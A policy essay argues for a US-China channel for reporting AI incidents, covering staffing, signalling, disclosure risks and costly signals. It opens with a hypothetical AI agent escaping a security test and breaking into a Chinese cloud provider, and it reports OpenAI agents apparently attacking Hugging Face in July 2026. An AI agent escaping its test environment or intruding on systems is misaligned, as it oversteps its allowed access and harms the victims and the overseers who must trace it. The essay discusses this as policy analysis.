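Suppose an AI agent at an American company escapes from a security test and breaks into a Chinese cloud provider that also stores government data. Chinese engineers can see that the attack came from American servers, but they cannot easily tell whether an intelligence agency ordered it, criminals used a stolen account, or the software did something nobody had asked for. A Tsinghua expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack.

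With a working channel, the company would stop the agent and inform a designated American office. That office would tell its Chinese counterpart when the break-in happened, which addresses and accounts the agent had used, whether any copies were still running and how to block them. The Chinese engineers could compare this with their own logs and report whether the activity had stopped. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends restricting the channel to technical information of this kind, making reporting voluntary, and having both sides exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel in working order.

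The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the company running the agents might be the slowest part of this process. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to reach its own conclusion. The victim therefore needs to be able to ask first, and the American office needs the authority to make companies search their logs quickly.

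A channel could make an unreported accident look more like espionage. Suppose Beijing thinks a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or espionage. It expects Washington to report half of all accidents promptly and to pass off one espionage operation in five as an accident. A prompt message then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 71%, but silence lowers it to 38%. An early message that American officials had seen the reports and were checking with American companies would reduce this danger.

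Logogram would handle attacks that clearly come from a state through other channels. That is sensible once the facts are known, but the receiving government will often be unsure at first whether a state is responsible. Ambiguous cases, including some that turn out to be espionage, would have to go through the incident channel first.

An emergency channel also needs someone to answer it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, but the PLA did not connect the call. As of 17 November 2026, public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap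 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes part of the difficulty to divided responsibility in both governments. At least nine American agencies and offices have some role in governing frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of model testing or talks with China.

In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models. He may have meant only attacks by criminals and spies, but the claim was wrong about Hugging Face. An official who believes this could blame China for the next accident before anyone has checked the logs, which is a reason to build the channel.

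### Three objections

Critics of such talks can point out that promises are easy to make and that a government may negotiate to gain time. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies for commercial gain, and ChinaTalk counts that visit among the cases in which an attractive agreement proved hard to enforce. But stalling works only if the other side stops competing while it talks, and neither government has stopped. Washington, for example, tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An incident report also contains details that the victim can check, so it can be useful even when the two governments distrust each other.

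Disclosure is a more serious worry. A report of a break-in could reveal that a company cannot control its agents, or show a rival what those agents can do. Some tests for dangerous abilities could also help people build those abilities. Governments can reduce these risks, but not eliminate them, by sharing addresses and account names without model details and by leaving out the most sensitive tests. A voluntary channel also lets each side stay silent about its most embarrassing accidents. If precise comparisons of capability showed two governments that they were nearly level, they might cut back on safety, so sharing information about incidents is a safer place to start than sharing scores.

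Better information may also confirm the fear. If the Chinese government were set on dominance, American talks with it might reveal that, as Pasechnik's defection revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. This would be a success if the aim was an accurate estimate. But leaders who had presented the talks to the public as proof of friendship would have a reason to ignore bad news.

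### Steps that would cost something

Almost everything the two governments have agreed to so far would suit a hostile state as well as a peaceful one, since either kind of state would want to avoid an accidental war. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. But a country that is behind in AI and short of chips would have reason to say this whatever its intentions.

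To send a costly signal, either government could let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, or let the other country's testers examine a frontier model before its release. In line with Xiao's proposal, Washington could publish a fixed boundary for its chip controls and keep to it even as Chinese AI improved. Beijing could open its leading developers' military contracts to outside checks. Each step would expose even a peaceful country to some risk, which is partly why neither government has taken any of them.

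None of these steps is strong evidence that either government would hold back in AI if it had the chance to pull ahead. The American decision to allow H200 sales comes closest, because it gave China useful computing power. But the sales also earned Nvidia money and served Lutnick's aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, so a hostile American government might have approved them too. Chinese open-weight releases have given American testers their best evidence about Chinese AI, but companies made most of the release decisions and had commercial reasons for them. China lost only a little goodwill with Russia by accepting the 2024 nuclear statement.
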